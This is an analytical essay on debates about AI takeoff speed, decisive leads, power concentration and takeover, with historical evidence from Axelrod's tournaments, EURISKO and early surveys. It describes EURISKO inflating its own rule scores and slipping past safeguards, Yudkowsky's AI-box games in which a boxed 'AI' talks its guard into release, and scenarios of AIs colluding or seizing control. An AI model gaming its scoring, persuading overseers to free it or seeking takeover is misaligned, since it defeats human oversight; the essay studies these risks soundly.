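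Yudkowsky didn't claim that this would happen overnight. A factory can make 25, 50, 90 or 99 per cent of itself and still need to buy one last expensive chip. If suppliers can deliver only enough chips for 1,000 new factories a month, the owner can't build any more than that, however cheap the other 99 per cent has become. While one country was getting past this stage, many others would be close behind and would still have their nuclear missiles. Even a country with fully self-copying machines would still need to design weapons or some other means of governing. He therefore thought nanotechnology could be reached gradually, with no country far ahead.

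He was less hopeful about what would come next. Suppose several countries with nanotechnology are racing to produce uploads, and one succeeds a day before the others. If its uploads think 10,000 times faster than people, they do more than a year of thinking in the first hour. If they use that hour to become ten times faster, they do more than eleven years of thinking in the second. A one-day lead in such a race could matter more than a ten-year lead does today.

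Later in the post he described a smaller advantage, in which a country discovers how to make its uploads think 50 per cent faster, fifty minutes before its rivals do. At 10,000 times human speed, fifty minutes is about a year, so the speedup gives the country an extra half-year of research, perhaps enough to find another improvement of the same size. He contrasted this with his own time, when a laboratory could announce a battery that was 50 per cent better and nobody would hear of it again because it was too expensive to make.

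Yudkowsky said he didn't really believe in this future. He claimed more generally that races become less stable as competitors move more of their production and research in-house. This seems right, although physical experiments would still limit the pace. One reader made this point by asking whether faster minds would speed up results from a particle accelerator. Another noted that if intelligence has an upper limit, a team with a thirty-minute lead may only reach it thirty minutes early. A third answered that thirty minutes near the limit might be long enough to break into the rivals' computers and destroy their work.

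In the comments, Yudkowsky explained why he thought AI could give one project a larger lead than Hanson's historical cases suggested. A new AI might find far more computing power available than anyone had known how to use, and projects would differ more because insight matters more. AIs with different designs would also find it hard to trade improvements with one another, and much harder to apply them to human brains. He added that even without a single leader, several AIs could stay evenly matched, trade improvements, reach a compromise and take off together, without any of them caring about people. Hanson's history therefore offers only limited reassurance. If leads stay small, no single machine would own the economy, but machines as a group still might, and the hope that they would police one another on behalf of people has its own problems.

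Carl Shulman, a guest contributor, brought the argument back to uploads, the technology that Hanson took most seriously. LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists his *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* directly after Hanson's account of how emulations might transform the economy. Uploads weaken one of Hanson's best points against Engelbart. An upload project depends on the small insights in its engineers' heads, and once it can upload an engineer, it can copy those insights as often as it likes. A project with 100 good engineers and the hardware for 100,000 uploads could run a thousand copies of each. The copies would still need chips and electricity from outside, and, as Hanson had noted in 1994, a thousand copies of one person may all get stuck on the same problem.

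Shulman's second post, *"Evicting" Brain Emulations*, is named for what happens to uploads that can no longer pay for the hardware they run on. In the market Hanson describes, more productive workers keep replacing less productive ones, and a replaced upload may be switched off. A million copies of one person who all face this on the same day would have an unusually strong common interest and know one another's minds very well, so they might organize against their owners much faster than a million strangers could.

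### A head start in numbers

If a project started with a millionth of the output of the rest of the world and doubled its output every month, it would match the rest of the world in about 20 months, assuming the rest of the world didn't grow. Twenty doublings multiply output by 1,048,576. If the rest of the world grew by 4 per cent a year, the project would need only about three more days.

If a second, identical project starts three months later, it is always three doublings behind and stays at an eighth of the leader's size. Once both are far larger than the old economy, the leader has 89 per cent of output and the rival 11 per cent, even though both grow at the same rate.

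The size of a lead therefore depends on how many doublings it spans. In an economy that doubles every fifteen years, a company three months ahead is about 1 per cent larger than its rival. If the economy doubles every week, three months is thirteen doublings, and the company is about 8,000 times larger. This is why Hanson's cases and Yudkowsky's scenarios give such different impressions of what a short lead can do.

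The assumption that every doubling takes a month also matters a great deal. The table shows what happens if each doubling takes 10 per cent longer or 10 per cent less time than the one before.

| Length of each doubling | Time until the leader matches the world | Size of a rival three months behind at that point |
|---|---|---|
| One month every time | 20 months | An eighth of the leader |
| One month at first, then 10% longer each time | 57 months | About 70% of the leader |
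| One month at first, then 10% shorter each time | Just under 9 months | Less than a three-thousandth of the leader |

Late starters catch up almost completely when growth slows down, but when it speeds up, the leader is out of reach within months. A project can therefore outgrow its rivals without starting far ahead, but only if its growth rate holds steady or rises through about twenty doublings, and Engelbart's team didn't complete one.

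Leaks affect the outcome more than anything else, because the rest of the world starts with a million times as much as the project. If everyone else learns the project's methods after three months and can apply them to everything they own, the project will have grown from one millionth of the world to eight millionths, and its share will stop growing. If they copy only some of the methods after three months and double every two months from then on, the project still overtakes them, but after 37 months instead of 20. For secrecy to work, the project has to keep its methods from nearly everyone for well over a year while it becomes one of the largest organizations on Earth.

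Trade slows the leader too. If the project spends 30 per cent of its income on outside supplies, then after 20 months it is buying 30 per cent of everything the rest of the world makes. Two months later it would need 120 per cent, which is impossible. Long before that, either its suppliers have to grow along with it, which makes them rich, or it has to make the supplies itself. This calculation combines Hanson's point about interdependence with Yudkowsky's point about supply chains, though they differed over how soon a project could do without its suppliers.

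Some leaks are dangerous. In his 1998 replies, Vinge imagined two states, each convinced that the first to build a superintelligence would win permanently. They spy on each other with increasingly good technology, and in the final hours both take enormous risks. The spying keeps them close, as Hanson would expect, but each side also learns how little time is left. Vinge thought a hard takeoff during such an arms race might be a real extinction event. He didn't assume that a fast takeoff had to start in one place, since his best guess that September was that a very fast one would come from many small connected processors.

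### Leads and feedback in recent AI

AI companies have since come closer to UberTool than Engelbart did. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff first wrote code by hand, then asked chatbots for short pieces of it, and from 2025 used agents that could write and edit whole files. Anthropic's product now helps to make its own next version. Unlike UberTool, Anthropic sells its product to anyone who pays, including people who might build a competitor, and buys chips that it can't make. A few minor patents could hardly fund the development of these systems.

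Leads between developers have been short so far. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and a rival's model overtook it in a widely followed public ranking about a year later. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since overtaken one another repeatedly. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and did not publish the method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model anyone could download, which did about as well as o1 on many tests. Learning from o1 that the approach worked was enough to help rivals catch up.

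This fits Hanson's expectations better than Yudkowsky's. But how much a four-month lead matters depends on how quickly the relevant ability doubles. The lead is a 26 per cent advantage if the ability doubles once a year, and a sixteenfold advantage if it doubles every month. Public releases also give no information about the models a company keeps to itself, and a company following UberTool's plan would not release its best one.

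The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, also offers new evidence on whether progress comes from big wins or small ones. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, 82 improvements made the training 33 times faster, an average of about 4 per cent each. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that each 1 per cent gain took about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed, but it considers the figure very uncertain.

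This supports Hanson's third lesson, with two reservations. An average can hide a few large gains among many tiny ones, and a contest to beat the latest record encourages small steps. The small steps still added up to a factor of 33, but they make it harder for one project to achieve such gains alone, unless it has machines that can try thousands of ideas. METR also had six AI models try to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 each to spend, and found that AI agents had contributed little so far.

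*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a more exact form to the central question from 1998, whether each gain makes enough further gains possible. It defines a number, like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease, that measures how strongly better AI speeds up AI research relative to how quickly further progress becomes harder. The effects of an improvement build up from one generation of systems to the next if the number is above 1 and die out if it is below 1.

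Suppose each doubling of an AI's ability takes twice as much research as the last. If doubling its ability lets the AI do only one and a half times as much research per month, the next doubling takes a third longer, and growth slows. If it lets the AI do three times as much, the next doubling takes a third less time, and growth speeds up. Hanson's first lesson, that the easy gains go first, is about the rising amount of research each doubling requires, while Yudkowsky's recursivity is about the rising amount the AI can do. Both happen at once, and whether growth speeds up or slows depends on which rises faster.

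We can't tell from the current speed of progress whether AI's self-improvement is feeding on itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that AI can improve quickly without this feedback, for example because researchers were very productive to begin with. AI can also cross the threshold at which the feedback takes hold before anyone notices an acceleration.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by a group of economists, uses a demanding definition of self-sustaining acceleration, which requires AI systems to keep speeding up progress without any growth in human labour, computing power for training or other outside inputs. AI companies have kept adding staff and chips, so their record can't directly show what would happen without that growth. The definition also distinguishes self-sustaining acceleration from the full automation of AI research, which people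 often confuse with it. A company could automate all of its AI research and still see progress slow down if new ideas became harder to find faster than its machines became better at finding them.

Two of the economists summarized the results in a research note for METR (2026). They think the most uncertain link is how much an increase in AI ability speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. A shortage of data, computing power or experiments could cause an acceleration to die out, but they found no overwhelming evidence for any of these limits and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They called their numerical estimates very loose and a first draft. They wrote that AI companies had published useful figures over the previous six months on how much AI helped their research, but had many more unpublished ones that would help answer the question.

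## Political arguments about who would own or command the machines

If one project got far ahead of the rest of the world and its machines obeyed every order, whoever gave the orders would have more power than any ruler in history. From the 1960s onwards, a few writers worried mainly about the people who would give those orders. Their arguments depend more on why governments and owners have had to treat other people tolerably well, and whether those reasons would last, than on how machines think.

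### Handing policy to a machine

Cade's warning of 1966 was about states, and in his story the rulers lose power along with everyone else. In the passages that lukeprog quotes, his reasoning goes like this:

1. Building a machine with superhuman thinking ability takes a major national effort, so a nation that builds one will want it to make major decisions of national policy.
2. If the government restricts the machine's information, the machine decides badly. If the government doesn't, it has virtually surrendered the nation to the machine's judgment.
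3. A nation led by a superior, unemotional intelligence would quickly come to dominate the world.
4. Somebody will therefore build one, if not in the West then in a country more used to dictatorship.
5. The other major nations must then hand over control to machines of their own or submit to a nation that already has.
6. In the end "a single supreme central authority" rules the whole Earth.

Dennis Feltham Jones published a novel with a similar plot the same year. In *Colossus*, the United States and the Soviet Union race to build superintelligent computers, and one of the computers takes control of the planet.

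Cade's second step treats information and authority as the same thing. A cabinet could show the machine every file it has and still reject the machine's advice. But competition would press it to accept. If a country that always follows its machine grows by 6 per cent a year, and one whose ministers sometimes overrule theirs grows by 4 per cent, the first doubles its size relative to the second in about 36 years. That is strong pressure, but ministers would have time to see it coming, whereas in a war they might have only days.

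The last step of Cade's argument doesn't follow from the others. Two nations with equally good machines could deter each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. For a single authority to emerge, one machine would have to gain a large lead or several machines would have to make a deal. Hanson later doubted that anyone would gain such a lead.

### States that no longer need workers

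Eric Drexler put the danger in the hands of governments that stay firmly in charge. In "Engines of Destruction", a chapter of his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, he considered AI together with replicators, machines that copy themselves:

1. States have needed people as workers, because human labour has been the foundation of power.
2. Replicators could make, move and grow things without human help, and AI could replace engineers, scientists, administrators and even leaders.
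3. A state with both could prosper while discarding anyone, or in principle everyone.
4. Mass killing has been expensive and hard to organize, and advanced technology would make it easy.
5. Totalitarian states killed millions of their own citizens in the twentieth century anyway.
6. Such states may therefore get rid of people wholesale once they have the technology.

Drexler applied this conclusion only to states that exist to exploit people. He thought a democracy would simply stop needing people as bureaucrats and taxpayers, and that some of the new possibilities might be welcome. This narrower argument assumes that a state's purpose survives the change. Officials may serve the public partly because the public pays the taxes, staffs the offices and fills the army. If so, a democracy that no longer needs people could slowly become a state that exists to exploit them, without anyone having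 planned it.

The fifth premise also weakens the first. Stalin's government badly needed workers and still killed millions of them through starvation, shootings and forced labour. If the need for labour protected people so poorly, removing that need takes away less protection than Drexler's argument suggests. The need may have protected people much better in ordinary times than in terrible ones, but Drexler didn't try to measure this.

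Foresight Institute's *Limits and Downsides*, a chapter from a later nanotechnology book that Drexler co-wrote, points out that molecular manufacturing could make everybody richer and still leave room for oppression, war and crippling taxes.

In 1970, I. J. Good asked whether rule by a few might be worse than human extinction. He wrote that if unconscious machines outlived humanity, the result would be a "zombie" world with a utility of zero. He thought many past societies, in which most people lived in misery and a few in luxury, had a utility below zero. By that reasoning, a cruel elite with obedient machines would be worse than unconscious machines that wiped everyone out. This ranking assumes that those miserable lives were worse than no life at all, and many of the people who lived them would presumably have disagreed.

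### The passage Bill Joy quoted

These worries reached a much larger audience in April 2000, when Wired published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy mainly feared that power would spread too widely. An atomic bomb takes rare materials and a large organization, so only governments had built one. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might let a small group, or one angry person, do comparable damage with little more than knowledge.

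But Joy also quoted a long passage about the opposite danger. He had come across it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and found out only on turning the page that the author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and injured many more. Kaczynski's passage, from his 1995 manifesto, supposes that machines can do everything better than people. If people let the machines make all the decisions, he argued, they will come to depend on them so heavily that switching them off would be suicide. If people keep control, he expected the following:

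1. Ordinary people may control their own cars and computers, but a "tiny elite" will control the large systems.
2. Better techniques will give this elite more control over everyone else than elites have had before.
3. Nobody will need ordinary people's work, so they will be a burden on the system.
4. What happens to them will then depend on the elite's character. A ruthless elite might exterminate them, a more humane one might use propaganda to lower the birth rate until they die out, and a soft-hearted one might keep them fed, entertained and medicated.

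Joy had personal reasons to avoid this argument, since one of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured his friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt that he might have been next. He called Kaczynski's acts murderous and criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning of this single passage and thought that calling its author a Luddite didn't answer it. He was right to judge the argument separately from the crimes, and the argument is close to Drexler's from nine years earlier.

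Kaczynski's weakest assumption about the elite is that all its members would share one character. An elite would contain rivals, and rivals sometimes compete for public support. In 1867 British Conservatives gave many working men the vote, partly to outdo the Liberals. But those men had something to offer in return, including their votes and their ability to make trouble. If the public had nothing that either faction could use, the factions could fight each other without caring what the public thought.

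Kaczynski thought that even if a soft-hearted elite controlled the machines, the result would be a disaster, because people would live like domestic animals. Samuel Butler had made nearly the same comparison in 1863. Hans Moravec was cheerful about a similar prospect, in which people would live on tax-funded pensions. Kaczynski and Moravec disagreed about how much self-government matters when people would be well looked after without it, and facts about technology can't settle that disagreement.

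The two dangers in Joy's essay call for opposite remedies, because spreading the machines around protects people from tyrants but multiplies the number of possible madmen. Suppose 10,000 separate owners each have a one in 100,000 chance a year of causing a catastrophe. Together they bring the yearly risk to nearly 10 per cent. Giving all the machines to a single owner, with a 1 per cent chance each year of turning into a tyrant, looks much safer. Over 70 years, though, that owner or a successor has about an even chance of becoming one, and nobody else would have the means to resist. (The numbers are invented, and with other numbers the comparison could come out the other way.)

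### Replies to Joy

Joy proposed "relinquishment", an agreement to stop developing the most dangerous technologies. On the Extropians list, a subscriber named M. E. Smith noticed that Joy's warnings closely followed Drexler's, and predicted that many members would object because Joy believed that people could and should prevent the end of humanity. In a message archived in May 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a different objection, accepting that Joy's threats were "more or less real" but calling his remedies unworkable.

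Max More wrote Extropy Institute's official answer, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He thought the chance that six billion people would all give up such useful technologies was practically zero, since governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. He argued that if only some people stopped, the responsible would be left unarmed against the hateful. Stopping would also abandon everyone the new technologies could cure. He therefore wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster and to work on defences against their misuse. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) also considered the developments inevitable, and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

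More also mentioned what may be his best point, that relinquishment would in practice bring authoritarian control, but left it for another essay. An authority able to make sure that nobody was building a forbidden machine would have to inspect laboratories and computers in every country, and would itself be a long step towards the central authority Cade expected. Partial inspection could still be useful, though. A rule that covers only a few very large projects needs far fewer inspectors than one that covers every workshop, so the strength of More's objection depends on how much equipment the dangerous work requires.

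He had less to say about the tiny elite. He hoped people would absorb the new technology into their bodies and businesses, so that there would be no separate race of machines to fear. Even if this prevented a division between people and machines, it could divide people who can afford the improvements from those who can't. As a model for humanity, More recommended companies such as Microsoft, which "embrace and extend" new inventions instead of suppressing them, although an American federal judge had ruled five weeks earlier that Microsoft had broken antitrust law to protect its monopoly.

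Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, defended a calmer view. John Seely Brown was the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid studied the social side of technology at Berkeley. They recalled predictions from the 1950s that every house would soon have its own nuclear reactor. But protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties greatly slowed the spread of nuclear power. Genetically modified crops had looked just as unstoppable until consumers boycotted them and Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds. Brown and Duguid accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were trivial.

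This is a good reply to anyone who thinks technology develops by itself, but a weaker one to Drexler and Kaczynski. Boycotts work on companies that need customers, and protests work best on governments that need consent. Drexler and Kaczynski argued that owners with sufficiently capable machines might need neither. The society that stopped the home reactor would have to act before owners had such machines, while boycotts and protests could still influence them.

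Brown and Duguid also claimed that Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation, and H. G. Wells, who expected technology to crush society, had helped prevent those futures by warning of them. They gave no evidence for this. Farmers grew far more food in the two centuries after Malthus's warning, partly by using fertilizer, but it is hard to credit his warning for that.

### Builders who keep the machine for themselves

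Nick Bostrom's early papers connect the political worry with the technical one. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom (2000) pointed out that once someone has made the first artificial mind, a second costs almost nothing beyond its hardware. He thought economists might count such minds as labour instead of capital. He wrote that if designers could control what the machines wanted, the machines could become highly capable "slaves" of whoever built or commissioned them, though the word might mislead if they wanted only to serve.

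Anyone who commands one obedient machine could copy it and command as many as the available computers can run. Rulers have always had to recruit officials one at a time, keep them loyal and replace them when they died, but the owner in Bostrom's scenario would have to do this only once, for the original machine.

Two years later, in *Existential Risks*, Bostrom classified the ways humanity might lose its future, of which extinction was only one. He called an outcome a "shriek" if advanced civilization survives but achieves only a small part of what would have been possible and desirable. One shriek is a repressive world government, which a small group could set up if it controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals. If the machine grew powerful suddenly, the whole future might reflect the peculiar values of its owners or designers. In another shriek, a single uploaded person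 improves himself until he can take over.

His 2003 warning that a machine's creators might build it to serve only themselves is one of these political arguments. Such creators would have made no technical mistake. This abuse becomes easier as engineers get better at giving machines the goals they intend, so solving the design problem doesn't solve the political one and could make it more urgent.

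The owners of the machines wouldn't have to be unusually generous for everyone else to live well, since one per cent of an enormous fortune might be enough. But people would depend on a gift that the owners or their heirs could stop giving.

Bostrom returned to the subject in 2006 in *What is a Singleton?* He defined a singleton as able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the major features of its territory, including taxation and the division of land. A singleton like the one in Cade's final stage could therefore end arms races, including the kind that drives Cade's nations to surrender to their computers.

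Whether a singleton would be good depends a great deal on how it forms. If a hundred governments create one by treaty, each starts with armies and money to bargain with, and can insist on courts, elections and limits on office. If a laboratory creates one by outgrowing everyone else, nobody outside it has the power to demand such safeguards. The laboratory's leaders might promise to hold elections later, but they would be free to change their minds.

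### Public control or many owners

Bill Hibbard wanted to train machines on human happiness, but he thought politics would decide what they learned. In a 2003 critique of the Singularity Institute's guidelines for Friendly AI, he argued that corporations and governments would set the values of the largest machines to serve profit or political and military power, whatever their own researchers preferred. He thought only a broad public movement could force these institutions to protect everybody, and that it would need laws and an agency to inspect the projects and enforce the rules.

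Hibbard was answering Yudkowsky, who had written in 2001 that any rules Congress adopted would probably be unworkable. Yudkowsky relied instead on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to handle Friendliness well. Hibbard thought this ignored the fact that scientists publish their ideas, sell them or develop them for an employer, and that a government can seize them.

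The Manhattan Project supports Hibbard here. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and about seventy colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan without first publishing surrender terms and giving the Japanese a chance to accept them. Although the petitioners were bright and had helped build the bomb, the decision was no longer theirs, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki the following month.

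Hibbard listed governments among the organizations that would build machines for power, yet he relied on a government agency to restrain them. Regulation can move command of the machines from a company to a state, but this protects the public only where the public controls the state.

That was the Extropians' usual complaint about government. Their principles favoured the rule of law, decentralized power and exchange over compulsion. Applied to superintelligent machines, the case for markets runs roughly as follows:

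1. Nobody is safe to trust with power over everyone else, and winning an election doesn't change that.
2. If many people own the machines, a person whom one owner treats badly can deal with another, and no owner can overrule the rest.
3. Regulation gathers control of the machines in a single place, where a tyrant could take it over.
4. So it is safer to let many owners develop machines under ordinary law than to put a government in charge.

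The record of centrally planned states gives this some weight. But the freedom to deal with another owner does little for someone who has nothing to offer. The market protects people as workers and customers, and the elections in Drexler's democracies may also depend on people being useful. Technology also does not reliably spread ownership. In the 1950s, the people who expected home reactors also expected them to end the power monopolies. Brown and Duguid noted that futurists who saw firms shrinking expected them to dissolve into markets, even though other firms were merging into ever larger ones.

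Dispersed ownership also has to be maintained. If one owner's machines grow faster than everyone else's, voluntary sales can concentrate property without anyone breaking a law. Antitrust rules could prevent this, but most Extropians distrusted the governments that would have to enforce them.

Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, complained that the Extropian movement hardly thought about the people who would lose out. He had met several of its leading members and shared much of their enthusiasm for technology. His most striking example is a 1993 interview in which the writer Mark Dery asked Moravec about the social effects of his robots. Moravec called them largely irrelevant, because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". When Dery said he wouldn't compare failed reptiles to people at the bottom of the economic ladder, Moravec replied that he would.

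Goertzel also remembered his friend Sasha Chislenko, a programmer who had left the Soviet Union and regarded government as almost entirely evil. Chislenko once told him, only half joking, that somebody should meter air and sell it, and let anyone who couldn't pay suffocate. Goertzel later learned that this was a variation on a common libertarian argument, which More often repeated, that air is dirty because nobody owns it. An owner would have a reason to keep the air clean, but could also cut people off, which is what matters if most people have lost their wages.

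Goertzel granted that free markets might be the best way to help the poor, though he doubted it. He was suspicious because libertarians wrote so little about how wealth would reach the poor. Some years earlier, he had suggested to the list that compassion might be an ethical universal. He got a few hostile replies, and then everybody returned to their previous subjects.

His criticism fits the movement's tone better than it fits each of its members. He admitted that Moravec had been playing devil's advocate, and Moravec was soon proposing taxes to support everyone the robots put out of work. Chislenko was generous in private life. More's reply to Joy also cites the billions of people who suffer from hunger and disease, but it doesn't explain how they would pay for the cures.

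The critic Dale Carrico held that nanotechnology enthusiasts gave too little weight to politics. A reader commenting on his blog post *The Superlative Summary* (2007) agreed, but suspected that part of the criticism was about their not sharing Carrico's belief that democracy is valuable in itself. The same distinction applies to More, who had thought about political power and disliked it. He neglected an economic problem, since he never explained what would protect a person with no property once nobody needed to hire her.

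### Evidence from past governments

The nearest precedent for Cade's dominant nation is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had the atomic bomb. It didn't use this lead to create a world government or to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. This counts against the idea that a state with a decisive weapon will automatically take over, but the bomb wasn't that decisive. The Americans had only about a dozen in 1947, and delivering them would still have taken crews, airfields and a public willing to fight. Nobody knows what Truman would have done without these limits.

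The historical evidence for Drexler's premise about labour is mixed. After the Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, the survivors' work was worth more, and English labourers won higher wages despite laws meant to hold wages down. But in much of eastern Europe, over the following centuries, lords dealt with scarce labour by tying peasants to the land. A ruler who needs workers may bargain with them or coerce them. Being needed gives people some leverage, but they also need other things, such as somewhere to escape to, if they are to use it to gain freedom.

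Modern democracies pay pensions to millions of people who will never work again, so a state can look after people whom the economy doesn't need. But those pensioners have votes and live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and their governments still depend on both groups for taxes and obedience. There has never been a country in which almost nobody works, and its situation would be different.

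Soldiers may be a more important check on rulers than workers are. In February 1917 the Petrograd garrison refused to go on shooting at crowds, and the Tsar fell within days. In August 1991 commandos declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. This check often fails too, as it did when the Chinese army obeyed orders in Beijing in June 1989, but rulers have always had to worry about refusal. If an order needs 300 people and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is only about 5 per cent. One refusal seldom stops an order, though refusals can spread. Three hundred copies of an obedient program would all make the same choice, though no government has yet had such an army.

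## Experiments, working systems and surveys

Anyone who wanted data before 2010 had to use substitutes, mostly small programs and questionnaires, because no government has had an obedient machine army and nobody has observed a superintelligence dealing with people.

### Cooperation between equals

Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, ran two computer tournaments around 1980 that people often cite as evidence that cooperation benefits even players who care only about themselves. He used a game called the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each scores 3, and if both defect, each scores 1. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other player scores 0. In a single round a player always does better by defecting, but the programs in Axelrod's tournaments played each other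 for many rounds and could respond to earlier moves.

Academics sent in 14 programs for Axelrod's first tournament, and he added one that moved at random. Each pair played 200 rounds. The winner, Tit for Tat, was also the shortest program. Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist, had written it to cooperate in the first round and then copy the other player's previous move. It averaged about 504 points a game. If both players had cooperated in every round, each would have earned 600. Axelrod published the results and invited new entries, and Tit for Tat won again in a field of 62.

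Tit for Tat can never outscore the player it is facing. It won because it did fairly well with nearly everybody, so the result depended on who else was playing. A more forgiving program, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it, but it came 24th when someone entered it in the second.

For people facing a superintelligence, the bigger problem is that Axelrod gave all his players the same payoffs. Against Tit for Tat, a program that always cooperates earns 600 points over 200 rounds. One that always defects earns 5 + 199 = 204, almost 400 points less, because Tit for Tat retaliates. Suppose instead that one player is so strong that the other's retaliation barely affects it, and it still scores 4 points a round when both defect. It earns 5 + 199 × 4 = 801 points by always defecting, so it has no selfish reason to cooperate.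 Cooperation loses its advantage once mutual defection earns the stronger player about 3 points a round, the same as mutual cooperation.

The programs also couldn't get rid of one another. A real machine might end the game after one round by eliminating everyone who could retaliate.

Axelrod ran a version in which successful programs multiplied and unsuccessful ones died out. A program that exploited weak players spread at first, then nearly vanished once those players had gone. It declined only because it depended on them. A machine that can do without people wouldn't be worse off if they disappeared. The tournaments are good evidence for instrumental cooperation and for the conditions it needs.

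### A program that changed its own rules

Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about in 1998, could change its own rules, unlike Tit for Tat, which always played by the same one. Lenat explained in his 1983 paper *EURISKO* that the program stored its rules of thumb in the same format as the concepts they worked on. A rule that recommended generalizing anything useful could therefore generalize a piece of mathematics or another rule.

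EURISKO's best-known success came in a war game called Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron. The game has more than a hundred pages of rules. Each entrant spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships, and the designs mostly decide the battles. Lenat typed in 146 concepts and a starting fleet of twenty large ships, close to what most human entrants would bring. EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated a battle, compared the winner with the loser, and turned the difference into a design rule that guided its next changes. Lenat ran this process for about 1,300 hours of computer time.

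The result was a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire sank about 15 of them and 5 of the opponent's 20, and by the fifth exchange the opponent had no ships left. Lenat won the national tournament in July 1981 without having played the game before. The organizers changed the rules to exclude such fleets, and he won again in 1982, mostly with fast ships that had no armour.

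People who cite EURISKO as a self-improving program tend to leave out Lenat's part in its win. After every 12 hours or so of running, he went through the results, threw out rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit and EURISKO 40 per cent, and thought that neither could have won alone.

EURISKO won mostly by finding loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 crew and put 101 on board, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Its fleet also included one tiny ship that hardly anything could hit. If the battle went badly, that ship could hold the line while the others withdrew for repairs, and then the battle could start again.

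This bears on the hope that law would restrain machines. EURISKO found uses for the rules that their writers hadn't foreseen, without breaking any of them or having any ill will towards the organizers. The organizers could repair the damage because they had a year between tournaments and only a title was at stake. Lenat thought the game suited EURISKO because no 100-page model of the world can be complete. Tax codes and company law are much longer, and people have had far more time to find their gaps, so a weak program would have a harder time with them, though a strong one might not.

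EURISKO also exploited its own scoring system. The program gave each rule a worth of up to 1,000, and one of the first rules it invented quickly reached 999. Lenat was excited until he worked out that the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever any part of the program made a valuable conjecture. He found such cheating very hard to prevent because the rules had access to all the code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually put a small part of the program out of their reach. The rule did on a small scale what Bostrom's self-pleasing machine would do, though without experiencing pleasure.

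Another rule stated that all machine-made rules were terrible and that the program should delete them. Lenat wrote that, luckily, this rule was one of the first EURISKO selected for deletion.

### Where EURISKO stalled

Lenat stored EURISKO's basic control code as data so that the program could improve that too. This was the part of the project closest to Good's intelligence explosion, but according to Lenat, the program's changes to this code "always resulted in bugs".

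The program did somewhat better with its rules of thumb. In about 500 hours on mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts and kept 200 that seemed interesting. Eleven of these were valuable new rules, and seven were new categories for organizing what it knew. But Lenat admitted that it found no powerful new rule specific to set theory or number theory. He suggested that too many great minds had already studied these fields, or that he had represented the mathematics too rigidly.

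His explanation of the slow progress is more interesting than the numbers. An earlier program of his, AM, had made small changes to short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp. Mathematical ideas happen to be short in Lisp, so a small change often produced another sensible idea. Rules of thumb were much longer, sometimes over a page, and a small change to a page of code usually just breaks it. Lenat spent years splitting the rules into pieces of about three lines, after which EURISKO's changes began to work again. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, admitted in 1984 that getting a program to learn new rules had been much harder than anyone first realized. (Brown was John Seely Brown, who would later answer Bill Joy.)

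A person removed the main obstacle to EURISKO's self-improvement by redesigning how it stored its knowledge. EURISKO could add categories to that design but hadn't come up with it. Clemmensen's partnership of human and computer has the same weakness.

When the argument resumed in 2008, Yudkowsky thought EURISKO had lacked "insight", the abstract understanding that lets people skip most of a search. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky was ignoring Lenat's own view that the program knew too little. In the comments on *Recursion Magic*, Yudkowsky's post discussing EURISKO, one reader wondered if there was a critical mass of intelligence, as there is of uranium, below which self-improvement dies out. EURISKO's history would fit that idea, but it would also fit the view that self-improvement dies out at every level of intelligence. We can infer from this one program only that the threshold, if there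 is one, was above the level of a 1982 personal computer with a few hundred rules, which hardly anybody would have disputed.

Vinge claimed that no prison would hold a superintelligence. Yudkowsky tried to test this by playing a locked-up AI in private text chats, and reported that the person playing the guard agreed to let him out in three of five games. He never published the transcripts, so nobody else can tell whether his arguments would work on a real guard or only on the few people who volunteered.

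### What researchers expected

Surveys can show whether informed people took the danger seriously, though they can't test what a superintelligence would do. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence. Asked about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half of those who answered called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

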